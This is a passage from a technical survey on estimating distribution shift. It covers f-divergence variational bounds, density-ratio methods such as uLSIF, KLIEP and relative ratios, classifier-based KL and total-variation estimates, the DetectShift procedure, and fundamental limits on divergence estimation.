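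With these two functions and λ = 0, the estimate always equals the squared difference between the two sample means divided by the variance of the training points, here 1.67²/3.5. It therefore cannot detect any difference between P and Q other than a difference in their means. Increasing the penalty lowers the estimate to 0.59 at λ = 1 and to −0.20 at λ = 10, although chi-squared cannot be negative. This happens because the penalty pulls the fitted ratio towards 0 rather than 1, the value that means no shift.

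### A formula for every f-divergence

Least squares is one case of a general method. For a convex function f, define the conjugate f*(v) as the largest value of uv − f(u) over all u. It follows that f(u) ≥ uv − f*(v) for any u and v. Now set u = r(x) and v = g(x), where g is any function of the input, and average under P. The left side becomes D_f(Q||P), and E_P[r·g] becomes E_Q[g], so

D_f(Q||P) ≥ E_Q[g] − E_P[f*(g)].

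The two sides are equal if g = f′(r), where f′ is the derivative of f, so the divergence is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the right side over all functions g. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, turned this variational form into an estimator. They replaced the two averages with sample averages and searched a chosen class of functions for the g that gives the highest value. That maximum estimates the divergence, and the g that attains it gives an estimate of r.

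For chi-squared, the substitution g = 2(s − 1) turns the right side into 2E_Q[s] − E_P[s²] − 1, which is −2J(s) − 1. Maximising it over s is the same as minimising the least-squares objective J.

For KL, f(u) = u log u and f*(v) = exp(v − 1). The optimum is g = 1 + log r, so it is natural to write g = 1 + log s. The bound becomes the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan objective,

KL ≥ E_Q[log s] − E_P[s] + 1.

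This is the expression that the von Mises correction produced for a density estimate. Here the same expression also serves to choose s.

A different bound follows if we multiply s by a constant c and choose the best c. The right side is then E_Q[log s] + log c − c·E_P[s] + 1, which is largest at c = 1/E_P[s]. Putting this value back gives the Donsker–Varadhan objective,

KL ≥ E_Q[log s] − log E_P[s],

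more often written with T = log s as E_Q[T] − log E_P[exp(T)]. For the same s, it is never lower than the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan value, and it gives the exact divergence even if s is 10 per cent higher than r everywhere. For the same reason, its maximum determines r only up to a constant factor, so the user must rescale s to average 1 under P before using it as a ratio.

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) builds this rescaling into the fit. It maximises the average of log s over the test points, subject to s averaging 1 over the training points. Because of the logarithm, there is no closed-form solution, which is why Kanamori and colleagues preferred squared error. If log s, before rescaling, is a weighted sum of fixed functions, KLIEP maximises the sample version of the Donsker–Varadhan objective.

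Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed that least squares, KLIEP and logistic regression on a label for which sample a point came from all minimise the same kind of error, a Bregman divergence between s and r. With g = f′(s), this error is exactly the amount by which the variational bound falls short:

D_f(Q||P) − bound = E_P[f(r) − f(s) − f′(s)(r − s)].

At each point, the bracket is the height of f at r above the tangent line drawn at s. This height is non-negative because f is convex. For chi-squared, it is (s − r)².

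### Underestimates and overestimates

If the class of functions does not contain the true ratio, the best s in the class has a positive error, so the estimated divergence is too low even with unlimited data. Suppose we fit r by least squares with powers of x in the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 0 and m and variance 1. The table gives the chi-squared value the fit would reach with unlimited data and no penalty.

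| Functions in the model | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, x | 1 | 9 |
| 1, x, x² | 1.5 | 49.5 |
| 1, x, x², x³ | 1.67 | 171 |
| True value | 1.72 | about 8,100 |

A model for log r does much better here, because log r is linear in x. The Donsker–Varadhan objective with T(x) = ax reaches its maximum at a = m and gives the exact KL divergence, m²/2. But if Q instead has mean 0 and variance 4, the best linear T is zero, so the estimate is 0, although the true KL divergence is 0.81 nats. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the shift is small or that the model cannot represent it.

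A richer class reduces this error but creates another, overestimation, when the same points are used to choose s and to evaluate it. Suppose the two samples share no points, and s is M at every test point and nearly 0 at every training point. The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan objective on these samples is then about 1 + log M, which grows without limit as M does, even if P and Q are equal. Penalties and restricted classes prevent such extreme fits but leave some overestimation. With 100 non-constant functions, no penalty and 1,000 points from each of two equal distributions, the uLSIF estimate of chi-squared averages about 100 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.2, although the true value is 0.

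The remedy is to fit s on one part of the data and evaluate the objective on the rest, as Ribero and colleagues do. For a fixed s, the held-out Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan value is then not too high on average, though a single value can be. The Donsker–Varadhan value can be too high even on average, because it subtracts the logarithm of a sample average. That logarithm is on average lower than the logarithm of the true mean, so subtracting it pushes the estimate up.

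The sample size determines how large the class can be. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their KL estimate has an error of order 1/√n if the class contains r and consists of functions with more than d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem also limits how large or small the candidate ratios can be.

Neural networks are a popular model class because they can represent complicated density ratios over images and other high-dimensional inputs. They have no closed-form solution, so training relies on gradient descent, which may stop short of the maximum. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) keeps the least-squares objective but adds calibration constraints and controls the second moment of the fitted ratio. The second moment is the average of the squared ratio, which an unconstrained network can inflate by assigning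 very large ratios to a few points.

### Measuring against a mixture

Large ratios are hard to fit because few training points lie where r is large. One way to avoid them is to compare Q with a mixture of Q and P. For β between 0 and 1, the relative density ratio is

r_β(x) = q(x) / (βq(x) + (1 − β)p(x)).

The relative density ratio cannot exceed 1/β, since its denominator is at least βq(x). When β = 0, it is the ordinary ratio. Fitting it requires one change to uLSIF, as *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) explains. Each entry of H becomes β times the average over the test points plus (1 − β) times the average over the training points, while h and the solution formula stay the same.

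*Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) tested this on one-dimensional distributions with 300 points from each. In two cases, the true ordinary ratio grew without limit. The relative ratios for β = 0.5 and 0.95 were smoother, and their estimates were generally better.

The drawback is that the number now measures the distance from Q to a mixture that already contains some of Q, rather than the distance from Q to P. The chi-squared divergence from the mixture cannot exceed 1/β − 1, which is 1 for an even mixture. The values for the two normal distributions are as follows.

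| m | chi-squared against P | chi-squared against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| 3 | about 8,100 | 0.80 |
| 5 | about 72 billion | 0.98 |

The relative value differs little between large shifts. It can also be small when the test data contain inputs that are missing from the training data. In the earlier example, where the model was trained only on adults and 1 per cent of the test data are children, chi-squared is infinite against P but only 0.005 against an even mixture.

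In principle, we can recover the ordinary ratio from the relative one, since r = (1 − β)r_β/(1 − βr_β). But this conversion is unstable near the relative ratio's upper limit. With β = 0.5, a relative ratio of 1.98 gives r = 99, while 1.99 gives r = 199. The relative ratio is therefore more suitable for finding whether and where two samples differ than for finding weights or setting a radius against P.

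Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use the relative density ratio to compare real data with the output of generative models. They train a neural network to estimate the ratio of the real-data density to the density of an even mixture of real and generated data. The ratio is near 2 at points the model hardly ever generates and near 0 at points typical only of generated data. Their overall score is the squared Hellinger distance, an f-divergence, between the real data and the mixture. It cannot exceed 0.293, and a score near that limit means the real and generated data barely overlap.

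Xu and colleagues also prove that replacing each input with its ratio preserves every f-divergence between the two distributions, whereas other summaries can lose part of it. A histogram of the ratios for each sample can therefore show the whole shift in one dimension. This holds only for the true ratio, and a four-layer network trained on 1,000 points from each of two normal distributions misestimated both the ordinary and the relative ratio. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the error to such networks extrapolating linearly into regions without data, where an ordinary ratio can be very large.

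### Fitting the ratio locally

uLSIF fits one function to the whole input space. Holzmann and Meister instead fit a separate polynomial around each point x where they want the ratio. They minimise the same squared error but give nearby points more weight and points beyond a chosen distance none. The solution again combines a matrix from the training points with a vector from the test points. If the polynomial is just a constant, the method reduces to dividing two kernel density estimates with the same bandwidth. Higher-order polynomials can follow a slope or a curve in r.

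This method also works at the boundary of the training distribution's support, where nearest-neighbour density estimates have a large bias. If r has s bounded derivatives, the mean squared error of the estimate at a point shrinks like N^(−2s/(2s+d)), where N is the smaller sample size. No estimator has a better worst-case rate. For s = 2, halving the mean squared error takes about 3 times as many points when d = 2 and 64 times as many when d = 20.

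Holzmann and Meister estimate KL and similar divergences by fitting the density ratio r on a small part of the data and using the rest for a first-order correction. The error is of order 1/√n if r has more than d/2 derivatives and stays between two known positive constants. The von Mises approach requires about as many derivatives of both densities, whereas this method only requires their ratio to be smooth.

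### Following a path from P to Q

A ratio between very different distributions is hard to fit in one step, so several methods connect P and Q by a path of intermediate distributions. Let p_t be the density at time t, with p₀ = p and p₁ = q. The logarithm of the ratio is then the total change in log p_t(x) along the path:

log r(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log p_t(x) dt.

A neural network can learn the rate of change ∂ₜ log p_t(x), called the time score, from samples that mix points of P and Q in varying proportions. Earlier methods then evaluate the network at many times t and add up the results numerically.

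*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this last step. Its method represents the time score as a sum of terms h_k(x)g_k(t). The network computes each h_k, and each g_k is a bump in time with a known integral. Integrating over time replaces each g_k with a constant, so a single evaluation of the network gives log r(x). On an image task, this took 38 seconds instead of 284. The saving applies once the network has been trained.

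They tested the method on data that drift continually. P stayed a standard normal distribution while Q moved away from it in small steps. In one version the mean and variance of Q changed linearly, in another the variance grew as if from added noise, and in a third the mean moved so that the KL divergence rose by exactly 1 nat per step. With one evaluation per point, the estimates followed the true KL divergence closely. Two earlier path methods, with 50 evaluations per point, lagged behind large changes and underestimated the divergence as the noise increased. Q stayed normal in all three versions, so the true KL divergence could be calculated, but these tests don't show how well the method tracks less regular drifts.

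Its accuracy also depends on the shape of the bumps. In a test with 160-dimensional normal distributions and a true KL divergence of 40 nats, the mean squared error was 2.3 with Gaussian bumps and 456 with Matérn bumps, which are less smooth. The better of the two earlier methods had an error of 3.3 with 200 evaluations. Chen and colleagues advise using held-out data to choose the bumps.

### Using a known training distribution

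Sometimes P is a distribution that someone wrote down or a generative model whose density is available, so there is more to work with than a sample. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, needs only samples from Q and the score of P, which is the gradient of log p. The method starts from the Donsker–Varadhan bound with P and Q exchanged,

KL(P||Q) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[exp(T)].

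Liu chooses T so that its average under P is zero. The bound then becomes −log E_Q[exp(T)], which needs no sample from P. To construct T, Liu uses a field v that assigns a direction and a distance to each point. T is the dot product of v and the score of P, plus the divergence of v, which is the rate at which the field spreads out. Any v that meets mild conditions gives a T with zero average under P. If v is a weighted sum of fixed fields, finding the best weights is a convex problem, so every local optimum is also a global one.

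The fitted field also shows how to move P towards Q. If P and Q are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and m, the score of P is −x. With a constant field v = c, T is −cx and the bound is cm − c²/2. The bound is largest at c = m, where it equals the true divergence, m²/2. The field then moves every point of P by m, which turns P into Q exactly. In general, a small step along the best field only brings P closer to Q, and Liu repeats the fit after each step.

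The bound applies to KL(P||Q), not to KL(Q||P). Liu calculates it on held-out test points and treats a value more than two standard errors above zero as evidence of a shift, but warns that the sample value is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The experiments measure how well the fields correct a model, not how accurate the estimated divergence is. In one, a change in the prior distribution had made a pretrained sampler inaccurate. A classifier could tell its output from reference samples with an accuracy of 0.724, where 0.5 means they are indistinguishable. The correction lowered this to 0.523, and retraining on 100,000 new simulations lowered it to 0.511. Liu expects difficulty when probability has to move between separate clusters, because simple fields cannot represent such a move and very flexible ones can make the ratio estimate unstable in high dimensions.

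## How can a classifier estimate the shift?

If a classifier predicts whether a point comes from the test or the training sample, a short formula converts its predicted probabilities into the density ratio r. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including standard ones for images and text.

### From probabilities to the ratio

We pool the points from both samples and label each one by its origin, "training" or "test". We then split the pool at random into a fitting part and a held-out part, and train a classifier on the fitting part to predict a point's origin. Let c(x) be the classifier's predicted probability that input x came from the test sample, and let n_train and n_test be the numbers of training and test points in the fitting part.

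Around any x, the fitting part contains test and training points in the proportion n_test·q(x) to n_train·p(x). An ideal classifier therefore outputs

c(x) = n_test·q(x) / (n_test·q(x) + n_train·p(x)).

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and leaves (n_test/n_train)·r(x), so

r(x) = (n_train/n_test) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

Suppose the fitting part has 9,000 training points and 1,000 test points, and c(x) = 0.25. The odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying them by 9 gives r(x) = 3. The point is three times as likely under Q as under P, and c(x) is below one half only because there are more training points than test points.

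The average of log r over the held-out test points then estimates the KL divergence. In the example where P and Q are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, log r(x) = x − 1/2. If the two samples are equally large, the ideal classifier's log-odds are also x − 1/2. Logistic regression can represent them exactly because it models the log-odds as a linear function of x. Since x has mean 1 under Q, the estimate approaches the true KL divergence of 0.5 as the samples grow.

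A linear model can also miss a shift completely. Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, give an example with two standard normal variables that are independent under P and correlated under Q. The best linear classifier outputs one half everywhere, so the estimated KL divergence is 0, while the true value is 0.83 nats for a correlation of 0.9. Adding the squares and the product of the two variables as inputs would fix this, because the true log-odds are a weighted sum of these terms and a constant.

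### What accuracy measures

In the normal example, the best guess is "test" when r exceeds 1, which happens when x is above 1/2. This rule is right for 69.1 per cent of points from each distribution. Twice the accuracy minus 1 gives the total variation, 2 × 0.6915 − 1 = 0.383.

A classifier that labels inputs as "training" or "test" gives a lower bound on the total variation between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. Let A be the set of inputs it labels "test". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on test points and on training points, is (Q(A) + 1 − P(A))/2. Twice this minus 1 is Q(A) − P(A), which is at most the total variation by definition. A poor classifier gives a looser bound, but still a valid one. As with the regression estimates, the accuracy must be measured on held-out points, and sampling error can still push the result above the total variation.

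Balanced accuracy matters when the samples differ in size. With nine training points for every test point, labelling everything "training" gives 90 per cent ordinary accuracy but only 50 per cent balanced accuracy. The boundary r = 1 is then at c = 0.1 instead of c = 0.5.

The estimate depends only on which side of the boundary each point falls, so it tolerates inaccurate probabilities. In *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023) chose total variation partly for this reason. They look for corrupted columns in a dataset, such as readings from a faulty sensor. They train a random forest to separate the two samples and average its held-out estimates over five splits. They then remove the columns that contributed most to the separation and retrain, usually until the estimated total variation falls to 0.02 or half the columns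 are gone.

The proxy A-distance, common in research on adapting models to new domains, rescales the same accuracy. For samples of equal size, it is 2(1 − 2 × error), where the error is the share of points the classifier assigns to the wrong sample. It ranges from 0 for random guessing to 2 for perfect separation, and is 0.766 in the example with normal distributions.

The A-distance is twice the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any set in a chosen collection, such as the sets that a linear classifier can separate from the rest. Computing it requires finding the classifier with the lowest possible error, which is computationally infeasible for linear classifiers in general. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues therefore minimised a convex loss instead, which gives only a proxy for the A-distance. *Domain-Adversarial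 Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains a linear support vector machine or a small neural network on one part of the data and calculates the proxy from its error on the rest.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples cannot give accurate estimates of total variation or KL for arbitrary distributions. Restricting the sets makes accurate estimates of the distance possible if the class of classifiers has limited complexity. The restricted distance is never larger than twice the total variation.

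The distance also depends on how the inputs are represented. Ben-David and colleagues compared financial news with biomedical abstracts under three representations. They also trained a part-of-speech tagger on the news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and measured its error on the abstracts.

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Tagging error |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million yes-or-no features | 1.796 | 25% |
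| 200 random combinations of these features | 0.223 | 56% |
| 200 combinations learned from features common to both domains | 0.211 | 22% |

A distance of 1.796 means the classifier identified the source of about 95 per cent of the examples. The random combinations made the two sources hard to tell apart, but they removed information that the tagger needed. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) notes that no threshold on the scale from 0 to 2 separates similar datasets from dissimilar ones.

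### Testing whether anything has changed

The same accuracy can be used to test whether P and Q differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analyse this test for samples of equal size in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. If P equals Q, the classifier has a 50 per cent chance of labelling each held-out point correctly, so its accuracy on n held-out points is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 100 points, an accuracy above 58 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level.

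Their formula for power, the probability of detecting a real shift, shows how the required sample size depends on the size of the shift. In the normal example with an ideal classifier, 100 held-out points are enough to detect a difference of 1 between the means with 99 per cent probability. If the difference is 0.1, the ideal accuracy is only 52 per cent, and the same power requires 10,000 points. In practice, some of the data must be used to fit the classifier. Using more points for fitting improves the classifier but leaves fewer for the test.

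Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried a small neural network on papers from a machine-learning conference. It distinguished all five pairs of subject categories in every trial, with 138 to 394 held-out examples. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy had a power of 0.88 to 1.00 on the same pairs.

Accuracy discards some information, because a correct guess counts the same whether c is 0.51 or 0.99. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this discreteness and the need to split the sample as the two main disadvantages. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the predicted odds, which approximates a likelihood-ratio test and so should lose no information in large samples. But the loss from using accuracy may be modest. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) found that the accuracy of a standard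 linear classifier achieves the best possible rate of detection for normal distributions that differ only in their means and have a known covariance.

A significant result does not mean the shift is large. With a million held-out points, an accuracy of 50.2 per cent is four standard errors above chance, but the corresponding lower bound on total variation is only 0.004.

### When the probabilities are too extreme

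The KL estimate depends on the predicted probabilities themselves, so those probabilities must be calibrated. If a classifier is calibrated, about 75 per cent of the points to which it gives a probability of 0.75 are test points. An overconfident classifier outputs probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Suppose a classifier in the normal example multiplies the correct log-odds by a factor a, so that log r̂ = a(x − 1/2). Its guesses do not change, so the total variation is still 0.383. With unlimited held-out data, the other quantities are as follows.

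| Factor a | Average of log r̂ under Q | Average of r̂ under P | Donsker–Varadhan value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0 |

The average of log r̂ is proportional to a, so doubling the log-odds doubles the estimated KL divergence. Mukherjee and colleagues use the Donsker–Varadhan value instead. It is a lower bound, so only sampling error can make it overestimate the KL divergence, but it falls to 0 when a = 2. The third column, the average of r̂ over the held-out training points, should be 1, so a value of 2.72 would reveal that the log-odds are wrong.

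Classifiers are often overconfident. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) explains that a flexible network that already separates the points it was fitted to can keep reducing its loss on them by pushing its outputs towards 0 and 1. The paper also cites a proof that logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and the data far outnumber its parameters, although this error disappears as the sample grows. Mukherjee and colleagues are more optimistic about networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, and found that theirs were well calibrated. In their experiments, neural networks estimated the divergence better than boosted decision trees did.

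One remedy is to recalibrate the classifier on separate data by passing its outputs through an increasing function. Beta calibration, for example, can multiply the log-odds by a constant, and a factor of 1/2 would correct the last row of the table. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits an increasing step function, but if the highest step contains only test points, the recalibrated probability there is 1 and the estimated ratio is infinite.

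Recalibration recovers the true ratio only if the classifier ranks the points in the order of r. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one can recalibrate even a classifier that approximates the ratio poorly. The recalibrated odds give the exact density ratio of the classifier's output, rather than of the input. By the data-processing inequality, the resulting KL divergence is at most KL(X). For example, a classifier that outputs 1/2 for every point in two equally large samples is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimate of 0.

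Another remedy is to train the classifier to be less confident. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) studies balanced classifiers, whose predicted probability of "test" averages one half over the two distributions. It proves that they tend to be less confident than the ideal classifier in a particular average sense. But balance does not guarantee an accurate KL estimate. In the normal example, every classifier in the table is balanced by symmetry, including the one whose estimate is twice the true divergence.

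Calibration is especially difficult when P and Q are far apart, because the classifier can separate the samples almost perfectly and its outputs cluster near 0 and 1. Like the time-score methods, telescoping follows a path from P to Q, but it trains a separate classifier for each pair of neighbouring distributions on the path and multiplies the estimated ratios.

For normal distributions with means 0 and 3, one could train three classifiers to separate means 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. Their log ratios are x − 0.5, x − 1.5 and x − 2.5. At x = 3, a typical test point, these add up to 4.5, the true KL divergence. But more than half of this sum comes from the first classifier, which was trained on hardly any points near 3. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* avoids this mismatch in its application by changing one variable at a time, so that the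 KL divergences of the steps add up exactly to the total.

### Five shifts with one method

DetectShift, a procedure by Maia Polo and colleagues, uses the classifier estimate of KL to measure the shift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, in the distribution of each alone, and in the distribution of each given the other. All five measurements are in nats and averaged over Q, so their sizes are comparable.

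| Distribution | How DetectShift estimates its shift | Comparison data for the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y together | classifier on inputs and labels | shuffle the origins |
| X | classifier on inputs | shuffle the origins |
| Y | classifier on labels, or label frequencies | shuffle the origins |
| X given Y | joint estimate minus estimate for Y | shuffle the origins among points with the same label |
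| Y given X | joint estimate minus estimate for X | draw new labels from a model of Y given X |

The subtractions follow from the chain rule for KL. To get a p-value, DetectShift creates B modified versions of the held-out data in which the tested distribution is the same in both samples, and recalculates the estimate on each. If k of these estimates are at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

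The method for X given Y requires discrete labels, so continuous labels must first be divided into bins. The method for Y given X is a conditional randomisation test. It fits a model of the label given the input, replaces every held-out test label with a random draw from this model, and checks whether the real labels indicate a larger shift than the simulated ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, when a distribution has not shifted, its test raises a false alarm with at most the chosen probability. This limit holds exactly for the first three tests and, if labels are discrete, for X given Y. For Y given X, the limit rises by the total variation between the simulated and real joint distributions of all held-out test labels. Even a small error in the model can make this increase large. For example, if each label is positive with probability 0.50 and the model gives 0.52, the total variation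 over 1,000 test points is about 0.47, so the guaranteed limit rises from 5 to 52 per cent.

The guarantee applies separately to each test. If nothing has shifted, the label model is accurate, and each of the five tests uses a 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 25 per cent.

The guarantee also places no limit on the error in the estimated size. It holds for any fixed classifier, however poor, because the same classifier scores the original and the modified data. If the classifier doubles every log ratio, all the estimates double and the p-value stays the same. An error in a subtracted term can also distort the reported size of a conditional shift without affecting its p-value. Drawing new labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so the estimate for X is the same in every modified dataset and cancels from the comparison. The estimate for Y also cancels when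 the origins are shuffled among points with the same label.

### DetectShift in experiments

Maia Polo and colleagues used a simulation to test how dimension affects the power to detect a shift in X. They shifted one coordinate by 0.24 standard deviations and added up to 399 coordinates of pure noise, which left the true divergence at 0.029 nats. They compared DetectShift with a classifier accuracy test and an older method that divides the inputs into bins and estimates total variation. The binned method with 4 dimensions had about the same power as the two classifier methods with 400. With 5 or more dimensions, the binned method would have had fewer than two points per bin.

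The comparison favours DetectShift because DetectShift used logistic regression and the true log ratio was linear. The same model would not have detected a change in the correlations between coordinates. The experiment also measured how often each method detected the shift, not how close the estimated KL divergence was to 0.029.

DetectShift also detected conditional shifts better than its competitors in low-dimensional simulations. But in the test for Y given X, all methods received the correct distribution of the labels under no shift, which nobody would know in practice.

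In a larger application, Maia Polo and colleagues sampled 20,000 Brazilian consumers per month from credit records covering August 2019 to May 2020. The inputs were five financial features, and the label recorded whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt payment within the next three months. The total shift, the shift in X and the shift in X given Y all grew from the start. From February 2020, whose labels already covered the first months of the pandemic, the total moved away from the other two, which means that the shifts in Y and in Y given X accounted for more of it. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that longer payment periods and lower interest rates were the reason, but call this speculation.

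In an experiment with handwritten digits, P consisted of images from the MNIST dataset and Q was a mixture of MNIST and USPS images, with up to half from USPS. DetectShift found shifts in X, in X given Y and in the total, but no clear shift in Y or in Y given X. This suggests a covariate shift, so Maia Polo and colleagues reweighted the training images by the estimated density ratio. A logistic regression trained on the reweighted images predicted the digits in the mixture better than one trained without weights. However, each dataset had only about 310 held-out images, so the test could have missed a small change in Y given X.

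They also created label shifts in two image datasets and a collection of product reviews by changing the proportions of the classes. Large pretrained networks converted the images and texts into features for the classifier. Except when the change in proportions was small, DetectShift detected every type of shift but a shift in X given Y. This was correct because the images and texts within each class had not changed. The competing methods did not detect the resulting shift in Y given X.

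### Errors in the subtraction

The estimate of a conditional shift is the difference between two classifiers' estimates, so their errors can add up. In the influenza example, the total shift was 0.154 nats, of which 0.059 came from X and 0.095 from Y given X. If the joint estimate is 20 per cent too low and the estimate for X is 20 per cent too high, the estimated conditional shift is 0.123 − 0.071 = 0.052 nats, little more than half the true value.

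The error is most serious when X shifts a lot but Y given X changes little or not at all. Suppose KL(X) is 4.5 nats and Y given X has not changed, so the joint divergence is also 4.5 nats. If the estimate for X is exact but the joint estimate is 10 per cent too high, the difference is 0.45 nats, which looks like a real concept shift although there is none. If the joint estimate is 10 per cent too low, the difference is −0.45 nats. This error is detectable, because a KL divergence cannot be negative and so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

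Lower bounds do not solve this problem. The Donsker–Varadhan formula can make both estimates too low, but subtracting an underestimate of KL(X) biases the result upward. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a related quantity, the information that one more feature provides about a label. It estimates this information as the reduction in a classifier's loss when the feature is added. The bias can be positive or negative because it is the difference between two KL divergences, each measuring how far the classifier's predictions are from the ideal ones.

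Subtraction can still work well. Mukherjee and colleagues estimated the dependence between two variables given a third, both as a difference of two classifier estimates and as a single divergence from simulated data. The difference performed best among the methods they compared. Using the same held-out points for both estimates, as DetectShift does, also helps because some of the sampling noise cancels. With ideal classifiers and no change in Y given X, the two log ratios would be equal at every point, so the difference would be exactly zero.

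*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) avoids the subtraction. Its classifier-based test learns to predict whether a pair (x, y) came from the training or test data, then weights the held-out training points by the density ratio of the inputs so that their inputs are distributed like the test inputs. If the distribution of Y given X has not changed, any classifier has an expected weighted accuracy of one half. If it has changed, twice the expected weighted accuracy, minus 1, is a lower bound on the total variation between the two distributions of Y given X, averaged over the test inputs. The test still depends on an accurate density ratio, so the paper reserves a larger share of the data for estimating it.

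## How wrong can these estimates be?

An estimate of KL or chi-squared can be too low by any amount, because the sample may contain no points from the region that determines the divergence. Most methods also become biased or unstable when the divergence is large because P and Q barely overlap.

### No upper bound without assumptions

Suppose Q is identical to P except that, with probability 0.0001, it draws from a region where P has no mass. KL and chi-squared are then infinite, while total variation is only 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 test points misses the region with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent, and a sample that misses it has the same distribution as a sample from P.

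An upper bound on KL is useful only if it is usually finite when Q equals P, say in 95 per cent of samples. For the Q above, any procedure that meets this standard returns a finite bound in at least 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of samples, and all of those bounds are wrong because the true KL is infinite. More data would reveal this region, but for any sample size there is a rarer region that the sample will probably miss.

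Requiring P to cover the region does not help much. If P gives it a probability of 10^(−20) instead of zero, the samples look the same as before. KL is then only 0.004 nats, but chi-squared is about 10^12.

A known limit R on the density ratio caps KL at log R, but the data may not narrow the range any further. Zhao and Lai show this with a uniform P on the interval from 0 to 1 and a Q whose density is constant on each of many small subintervals. For example, if the interval is cut into ten billion equal pieces and Q is uniform on a random 1 per cent of them, the ratio never exceeds 100 and KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats. But 1,000 test points will almost certainly all fall in different pieces, so nobody could distinguish them from 1,000 draws from P. A tighter upper bound therefore also needs an assumption that rules out such jagged densities, which is why the convergence results for nearest-neighbour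 estimators assume smoothness.

### A limit from below

An obvious difference between the samples is evidence of a large divergence, but it can only justify a limited lower bound. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved this for any method that computes a lower bound on KL(Q||P) from N training points and is wrong with probability at most δ, whatever P and Q are. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the bound it returns is no higher than log N.

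The proof compares P with a slightly contaminated version of it,

P′ = (1 − 1/N)·P + (1/N)·Q.

The density of P′ is everywhere at least 1/N times that of Q, so the ratio of Q to P′ never exceeds N and KL(Q||P′) is at most log N. A sample of N points from P′ contains no point from the Q component with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4. When this happens, the sample is distributed exactly like one from P. So if the method returned a value above log N with probability greater than 4δ on samples from P, it would do so with probability greater than δ on samples from P′. Those values would exceed KL(Q||P′), which contradicts the guarantee.

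With N training points, we cannot rule out that one training case in N resembles the test data, in which case the KL divergence is at most log N.

| Training points | Highest lower bound on KL, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1 million | 13.8 |
| 485 million | 20 |

More test points do not raise this limit, because the proof holds even if the method is given Q exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result for the more common case of n points from each distribution, where the limit is log n. McAllester and Stratos also note that their result contradicts an earlier theorem, which stated that neural networks could give accurate estimates from far fewer samples. They say the proof of that theorem misapplies an inequality.

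The limit applies only to guarantees that hold for all distributions, so estimates that rely on assumptions about the distributions can exceed it. If P and Q are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 10, the KL is 50 nats. With 10,000 points from each, no distribution-free lower bound can reliably exceed 9.2 nats. But if we assume that both distributions are normal with variance 1, we only have to estimate the difference between the means, which gives 50 nats with a standard error of about 0.14. This assumption excludes the contaminated distribution P′, which is not normal. If one training case in 10,000 came from Q, the estimate would be at least 40 nats too high, and the training sample would often contain no cases from Q.

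Total variation cannot exceed 1, so rare events have little effect on it. For their rank-based estimator, Stein and de Frutos prove an upper bound on the average sampling error for any pair of continuous one-dimensional distributions. With 10,000 points from each distribution and a single comparison point (K = 1), the average error for total variation is at most 0.05. With K = 32 the bound is 0.83, which is hardly informative when the maximum is 1. These bounds apply to estimates of the divergence between ranks, which never exceeds the divergence between P and Q. The theorem does not cover KL divergence, because the slope of r log r is infinite at r = 0.

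### When P and Q barely overlap

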